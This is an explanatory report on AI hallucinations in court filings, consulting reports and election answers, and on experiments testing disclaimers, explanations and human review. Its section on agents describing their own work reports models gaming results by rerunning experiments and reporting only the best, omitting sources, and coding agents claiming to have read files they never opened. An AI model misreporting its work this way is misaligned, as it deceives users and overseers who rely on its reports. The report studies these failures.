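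A language model learns from huge amounts of text what such details look like and where they belong, so it can produce them without looking anything up. Many current models can search the web or a database first, but the finished sentence looks much the same whether or not they do.

Suppose people give a full citation for 90% of the claims they have checked and 10% of those they haven't. A citation then multiplies by nine the odds that somebody checked the claim. If a model adds a full citation to every claim, its citations don't change the odds, and a reader who still relies on them will trust its claims far too much.

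### Invented cases in court

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers in New York used ChatGPT to find cases because their research subscription covered few federal decisions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, they cited at least six decisions that didn't exist, complete with quotations. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

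Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake decision. He punished them largely because he considered it bad faith to keep defending the fake decisions.

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that find or imply that someone relied on material an AI had made up. Its entries from Brazil and Australia slightly predate *Mata*. The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025) and 2,334 from dozens of countries by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

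The total does not show how many lawyers were punished. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 2,184 entries available in October 2026, of which 1,492 came from the United States.

| US entries, October 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 |
| Lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers with a fine or an order to pay costs | 158 |

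The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. Many of the other entries record only a warning or a demand for an explanation.

US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But the worldwide quarterly total has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mostly to better models and tools. Part of it may disappear as he adds more decisions, because he finds some long after courts issue them.

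Charlotin told Robert that there weren't that many cases, all things considered. A much larger study by Sobel, Liu and Park partly supports this view. They examined millions of US court filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid citations, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). About 6% of citations were defective each year, including the years before ChatGPT.

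AI may still have invented many cases. If lawyers made ten million citations in a year and 6% were defective anyway, another 20,000 invented by AI would raise the rate only to 6.2%, which would be hard to detect. The researchers also say that AI's inventions are remarkably difficult to distinguish from human mistakes on this scale.

Counts of British court cases affected by AI problems differ because they include different things. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a search of published judgments that found at least 25 such cases in 2026. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 across the UK, including suspected cases.

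People can also come across an invented case without using a chatbot. A senior Crown prosecutor cited one in the High Court that apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

### Fewer inventions, harder errors

Current models invent sources far less often than the model used in *Mata*. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, though some still did.

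Search should further reduce invented references, because the model can copy a real one instead of composing one. But most tests of systems with search also count other mistakes. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites, put the error rate of legal research tools with search at 17% to 33%. That rate includes any answer that was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a test from about early 2025 in which ChatGPT's search was completely wrong on 57% of 200 queries. Both figures are too old to describe current products, and neither measures how often search systems invent sources.

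Citing a real source for something it doesn't say is now probably the more important problem. Sobel, Liu and Park distinguish whether a cited case exists from whether the citation describes it defensibly. Suppose a brief needs a case that lets a buyer cancel an order after a ten-day delay. A model with search may find a real case about a late delivery and cite it for that rule, although the judge decided something else. Anyone who looks up the citation will find a case with the right name and date, and may well not check what the judge decided.

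The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how easily a lawyer can miss this distinction. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist, although the cases did. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false account of the cases in place. He chaired the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November 2026 the court fined him $2,500 but did not punish the firm.

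Other lawyers have corrected their filings in similar ways. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the source of the largest payment in Vaquill's count, a lawyer deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims they were cited to support. The court called this a cover-up. Masnick reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

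### The Deloitte report

The same problem arose outside the courts in 2025, when Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the federal employment department for about A$440,000. The report reviewed the computer system that automatically penalises people on unemployment benefits who miss their obligations.

Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed a reference to a book that a colleague there had supposedly written. He had never heard of the book, and its subject was outside her field. The Associated Press reported that he found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Officials could have relied on that quotation when deciding whether the system was lawful.

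Deloitte issued a corrected version in October 2025 and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. Deloitte disclosed in the new version that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work, but did not say that the model had caused the errors. The department said the substance and recommendations had not changed.

That was probably meant to be reassuring, but it raises the question of what the references were for. Rudge told the Guardian that the new version sometimes replaced one fake reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim was not based on any particular evidence. The claims could still be true, and other parts of the review may have supported them. But if a writer reaches a conclusion before looking for sources, a list of references doesn't show that the conclusion came from them.

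### When an agent describes its own work

An AI agent carries out a series of steps, such as running experiments, and then reports what it did. The report can misrepresent work that nobody watched.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a way of training language models that worked better than a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had never seen.

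Neither model came close. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after the researchers allowed for its slower training and excluded gains from repeated runs, and Fable's method brought no improvement. The write-ups gave a different impression:

| Someone who read only the write-up would think | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The model had invented a new method | Its own reasoning drew on existing methods that the write-up barely acknowledged |
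| The mechanism it described in detail caused the gain | The mechanism did little |
| The reported score showed how well the method worked | The model had rerun nearly identical experiments, which let luck raise the score |

Rerunning an experiment is good practice if the researcher reports every result or the average, but it is misleading to report only the best one. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, the same as the baseline, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average, which looks like a small improvement.

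Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" while it was working, but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them at all in its write-up. Owen and Bye don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. It makes little difference to the reader, because most of the individual statements were true and the write-ups were misleading in what they left out.

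A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorised from its training data. Its output didn't mention this source either, so a reader might have thought the model had invented the method itself.

The same problem occurs in simpler tasks. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing collections of code or documents. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four-fifths of those runs, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything.

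Runs whose reports overstated coverage missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Dividing the work among several agents increased the number of files they opened, but their reports still overstated coverage. It would be better to have ordinary software list the opened files from the activity log, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's account.

### Chatbots and the 2026 elections

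Voters can also mistake a fluent answer for a checked one. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots and AI search services with questions people often type into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Some errors were harmless, but 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

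Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it had got comparable results from the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) found that 48% of the guides didn't name a congressional district and 22% of the rest named the wrong one, so about 11% of all the guides named the wrong district. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but mainly because they usually left it out.

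Amazon said it had found the cause of its assistant's errors and paused its voter guides. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, which supplies voting information. Google said its systems automatically compare claims with trusted data.

### Links, automatic checks and confident wording

OpenAI also told the Post that ChatGPT shows its sources so that people can judge their reliability. Links do make checking faster, but the answers in the nonprofit's test averaged about ten citations each, so citing many sources doesn't prevent errors.

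ChatGPT named the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, and cited a website that made the same error. The site labelled much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner told the Post, "I'm just a guy with a laptop." A reader who followed the link might have taken the matching answer as confirmation.

Links to official sources would help more, because election offices decide the dates and districts. States United Democracy Center (2026) studied nearly 1,000 answers from late 2025 and early 2026 and found that chatbots directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time.

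Automatic checks work well for invented court cases. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes a free tool that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record and flags those it can't find. Other errors need other checks:

| Error | What can catch it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Automatic lookup |
| The case exists but doesn't support the claim | Reading the case |
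| A later court overturned the case | A citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated a decision |
| The argument gives away a point the client could have won | A lawyer who knows the dispute |

A lookup will also flag many human mistakes. If human error makes 6% of citations defective and AI invents another 0.2%, AI accounts for only about 3% of the defects. A flag is therefore poor evidence that a lawyer used AI carelessly, but still a good reason to correct the citation. Sobel, Liu and Park similarly argue that courts should treat citation errors alike, whether a person or AI made them.

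The user also has to know whether the check took place. A lawyer for the insurer State Farm believed that her AI tool was connected to the legal database Westlaw and checked its own citations. Brinsa reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that she was mistaken and that nonexistent cases appeared across eight filings. The developer could have prevented much of this confusion by marking each citation "found", "not found" or "not checked".

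Expressions of confidence are a weaker safeguard. Claude introduced part of its guide for Wyoming with "Here's what I can confirm" and then listed two people as Senate candidates who were running for other offices. "90% sure" is useful only if the model is well calibrated, and a model can generate the phrase as easily as a citation. Most of the Post's voter guides included some warning, often below a long answer that was partly wrong.

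### Disclosure and sanctions

Courts can require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, or to certify that they checked the result. Disclosure is becoming less informative as more people use AI, because a label on nearly every filing wouldn't help a judge find the careless ones. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work.

A certificate about checking is more useful because it specifies what the filer must do. One US state's court rules now require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", which covers both invented cases and misdescribed ones. A careless lawyer can still sign without reading anything, but can't easily claim later that checking was the software's job. Courts disagree about whether such rules are needed. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered requiring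 a certificate for all filings but decided against it, while the Ninth Circuit required a firm it had punished to provide one for two years.

Sanctions are getting stricter in some courts. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, sent him on a three-hour course and wrote, "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse." In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a judge barred a lawyer from the case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

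It isn't clear how well sanctions deter others. The fine in *Mata* was famous, yet US entries involving lawyers rose steeply in 2025 and 2026. They might have risen faster without sanctions, since far more lawyers were using AI. Professional discipline also can't reach people who represent themselves, the largest group in the US data. Automatic citation checks when someone files a document would help them more, because the checks would flag a case that can't be found before the other side had to spend money looking for it.

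Courts seem to have found a sensible way to encourage corrections. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in 2026 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. If judges consistently reward candor, a lawyer who discovers a fake case has a reason to report it at once.

### Leaving text unchecked on purpose

Some people know that a text may be wrong and use it anyway, because checking takes time. Suppose a lawyer who bills $300 an hour would need three hours to read every case cited in a brief. Skipping the work saves $900. If one unchecked brief in fifty led to a $3,000 fine, the expected fine would be $60 per brief. The risks of suspension and a damaged reputation change the calculation, but small fines alone are unlikely to make checking worthwhile.

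Better training for lawyers won't help much in these cases, because the lawyer already knows about the risk. Refusing a filing until a lookup confirms that the cases it cites exist would help more, though it would still let through real cases that nobody had read. Clients and government departments can also require a record of who read each source and withhold payment until they get it.

Courts can rarely prove what someone was thinking when they filed a document, so they look at what the person did afterward. Zachariah Crabill, a Colorado lawyer, may have cited fake cases by honest mistake, but he discovered them before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and falsely blamed an intern. He received a suspension of a year and a day and had to serve 90 days of it.

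In an English assault case, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother and asked it for a victim's statement that would achieve "the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal refused the offender's challenge to his four-year sentence, but said no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A citation check would not have detected the problem, because the statement didn't need to cite anything. Someone would have had to compare the statement with the interviews or ask the mother whether the words were hers.

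## Experiments on warnings, explanations and human review

Many mitigations work only if they change what people do. For example, a lecturer has to heed the warning beside a percentage, and a reviewer has to reject the software's output when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people AI advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow the wrong advice. A good experiment also counts how often they reject correct advice.

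### Warnings and disclaimers

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people two hard questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. Participants answered each question, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again. They earned a bonus for correct answers. One group saw the plain advice. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer.

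The changes generally made people rely less on good advice as well as bad. Only the disclaimer helped people tell the two apart, and only on the law school questions. This may be because a warning to verify an answer is more useful when people have a way to do so. Readers can check an argument against the text in front of them, but they can't count the chickpeas in the middle of a jar.

The experiment may overstate how well disclaimers work. Participants worked on each question before they saw the advice, and they answered only four questions, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day may stop noticing the warning. Todkar (2026) found in *The Transparency Trap* that a disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much 52 people said it influenced them. However, they reported almost as much influence when there was no disclaimer, so the measure isn't very informative.

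Nobody seems to have run an experiment on written cautions like those Wisconsin requires with COMPAS risk scores. Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that these cautions give judges conflicting guidance, because the court that required them praised risk scores as accurate but also warned that the scores could contain errors and biases.

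The closest test is an older experiment, reported in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019). Members of the public predicted whether 50 Florida defendants would reoffend within two years. They then saw a computer program's prediction, with a note that the program was right for 68% of defendants, and could change their answer. The advice had only a small effect. But everyone saw the note, so the experiment can't show whether the note made them more cautious.

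A single accuracy figure also doesn't show a judge which predictions are less reliable. The program predicted that 18 of the 50 people would reoffend, but 24 did, and three-quarters of its mistakes were people it had wrongly predicted would not reoffend. It was therefore wrong about 3 of the 18 people it flagged and 9 of the other 32. A more useful caution would include the fact that low-risk predictions were less reliable than high-risk ones.

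### Numbers, highlights and traffic lights

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning that changes from case to case. The researchers gave 72 doctors six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors that the researchers had planted. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group's diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

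The rating was the average from three language models of different families, so these doctors got a second opinion as well as a clearer display. A light based only on ChatGPT's own confidence might have helped less. The three-model rating would also help less with real errors if the other models tended to make the same errors as ChatGPT. Because the doctors saw the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't separate their effects.

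Of the three changes that Bo and colleagues tested, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect on reliance, and it gave people a worse impression of the advice. Such highlights mark places where the model gave no single next word a high probability, which is easy to mistake for uncertainty about a fact.

None of these experiments compared showing people a percentage with showing them a band, a word such as "likely" or a frequency such as "6 in 10". An experiment with lecturers would be needed to find out whether they would accuse fewer honest students if Turnitin showed "24 of 60 sentences" instead of "40%".

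### Explanations

An explanation can help people spot an AI's bad advice, but it can also make that advice more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) is an influential test in which groups of about 100 people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school questions. Some saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review.

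On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. Explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right, but less accurate on the beer reviews and law school questions when it was wrong.

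The researchers also tried showing people the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall. This may be because people find it easier to doubt an answer than to find a better one.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases, with or without help from GPT-4. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than radiologists without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

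Part of this gain may have come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for this difference. It had no significant effect when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong, but this restriction also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most.

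A third format listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, with a short reason for each. When the first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. They followed wrong diagnoses only about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Listing alternatives may have made the radiologists less open to them, but the comparison is rough because it is based on seven cases with a wrong first diagnosis in the list and four with wrong step-by-step reasoning.

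### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think about a case before they rely on the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of doing this: asking people for their own answer first, making them wait for the AI's answer, and showing that answer only on request. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

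| | No AI | AI advice with an explanation | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The first column shows how people without AI did on the same questions. Making people think first recovered almost half of the accuracy they lost when the advice was wrong. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so they must have made less use of correct advice. Their accuracy when the AI was right, calculated from the averages, was about 67%, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice immediately.

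The value of such a design therefore depends on how often the software is wrong. If it were wrong only one time in twenty and the effects were otherwise the same, making people think first would lower overall accuracy by nearly four percentage points. The design could still be worthwhile where following a bad result does far more harm than ignoring a good one, such as when police decide whether to arrest someone.

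Participants found these designs more complex but didn't like or trust them significantly less. People who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong, so a developer who chooses the design that users trust most may end up with a riskier product.

When Bo and colleagues hid the AI's final answer, people relied on their own judgement more appropriately but took significantly longer. An extra minute matters little in a university misconduct case, but it would be a serious burden for someone who checks hundreds of alerts a day.

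### What human reviewers catch

Wrong AI suggestions can easily mislead experts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported on 27 radiologists who classified 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms classified correctly from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

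The suggestions were wrong much more often than a hospital would probably tolerate, so these figures don't predict how radiologists would do in practice. But an eye-tracking study may help explain why reviewers miss errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that when an AI failed to mark a cancer, the share of cancers the typical radiologist caught fell from 71% to 39%, and radiologists spent less time looking.

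Experience may protect better against AI errors in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, including some on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal with or without the AI, but there were only about three readers at each level of experience.

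*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes specialists wrote with and without first receiving an AI assessment of the patient, and found no systematic difference. This suggests that doctors don't necessarily copy AI output, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious error.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether human reviewers would stop a biased AI system from discriminating. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done arithmetic or played a trust game, and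 the professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

Some professionals decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they followed its advice as readily as those with the fair AI followed theirs. Professionals without AI tended to favour women, while those with the biased AI tended to favour men.

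Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, these reviewers chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. The bias still affected their decisions, so an employer can't take frequent disagreement with the software as proof that reviewers are catching the right errors.

In later interviews, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, but the law may not provide it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that human overseers have to consider EU discrimination law as well as the developer's measure of fairness. Courts have tended to apply that law according to context, so it can be hard to establish what an unbiased reviewer would have decided.

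### Training and feedback

Training is a popular remedy, but good evidence on it is limited. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check the system. All the doctors in the traffic-light trial had received AI training, yet the extra information still improved their scores. Neither result shows that training is useless. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that access to GPT-4 alone did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning in one trial, but that later work suggests larger benefits when doctors also learn how to use AI.

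In another part of their bail study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues told participants after every case whether the defendant had reoffended. This feedback did not make them more likely to follow the program's advice. Paying them for correct predictions didn't make them more responsive to the advice either, but paying them to agree with it did. If employees react similarly, targets for matching a forecast, like those UnitedHealth allegedly set, could easily outweigh what the employees learn in training.

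Most workers also get much less feedback than these participants did. A recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The professionals in the Commission's study said they lacked such feedback on both their own decisions and the AI's.

Early experience with a system can also lead people to trust it too much, as the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram experiment were meant to do. A deployer could instead train staff on old cases with known outcomes, including some that the software got wrong. These errors would appear about as often as they do in practice, so that staff don't learn to distrust everything the software suggests.

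### Why the Swedish mammography trial succeeded

The strongest evidence that people can do better with AI comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Earlier results showed a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

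The software scores each examination from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth at each score, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. In the trial, one radiologist read each lower-scoring examination, and two read each of the highest-scoring ones. The software also marked suspicious areas.

A patient could easily misread a score of 10 as more alarming than it is. The trial's figures imply only about 8 cancers per 1,000 women, and even if every woman with cancer had a score of 10, only about 8% of the women with that score would have cancer. The trial used the score mainly to decide how many radiologists looked at the images.

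That probably helps explain the result. A high score led to a second opinion instead of a diagnosis, and a radiologist examined every woman's images whatever the score, so radiologists could find a cancer that the software had missed. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, by contrast, the software suggested a classification, which was wrong in 30% of the later cases.

The main danger was that AI would give a cancer a low score, because only one radiologist would then read the images, perhaps less carefully than usual. The researchers checked for this by counting cancers found between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance but gives no sign that AI caused more missed cancers. The trial compared two entire screening procedures, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting, the marks on the images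 or the second readings.

### Can human review excuse a flawed tool?

Green examined 41 laws, official guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. In a London trial of live face recognition, for example, police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. People do override algorithms, but this often makes decisions worse, as when judges detain defendants whom a risk tool recommended for release.

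Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. If officials believe that a reviewer will catch the errors, they may adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, they can blame the reviewer, who had little say in choosing the tool or designing the work. Green recommends that an agency improve or stop using any tool it wouldn't trust without frequent overrides.

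Defenders of human review can reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, information that doesn't come from the software, and the authority to disagree. Allegheny County's call screeners could read a family's history and often caught faulty scores, which Green acknowledges. The Swedish radiologists could see the images themselves. These examples make the reply plausible, but none of the experiments described here varied how much time or authority reviewers had, so they can't show how much of either is enough.

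The reply also doesn't refute Green's proposal, which would allow human review. He wants agencies to publish evidence that a tool improves decisions and that its reviewers can do their job, and to get public approval before using it. The Swedish trial is a good example of such evidence. A small police department couldn't run such a large trial, but it could test its reviewers on past results with known answers. If they missed most of the errors, the department would have no good reason to tell the public that human review made the tool safe.

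| Mitigation | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Helped people judge when to follow advice on law school questions, in an experiment with 400 people | Didn't help on estimates that people couldn't check |
| Written caution about a risk score | No direct experiment found | May give judges conflicting guidance |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light for each case | Raised 72 doctors' scores by 7.6 points on average | Depends on other AI models noticing the error |
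| Explanation | 101 radiologists did best with step-by-step reasoning | The advice itself was also slightly better, and some explanations can make errors more convincing |
| Thinking before seeing the advice | Reduced agreement with wrong advice from 64% to 48% among 199 people | No gain in overall accuracy |
| Human review of AI advice | 1,411 professionals followed a biased AI as readily as a fair one | Reviewers can disagree often and still let bias through |
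| Training and feedback | Feedback after every bail case didn't change how often people followed advice | Little recent evidence from professionals |
| AI that decides how many experts look | Radiologists found 80.5% of cancers instead of 73.8% in a trial of 105,934 women | Tested on one task, with a specialist reading every examination |
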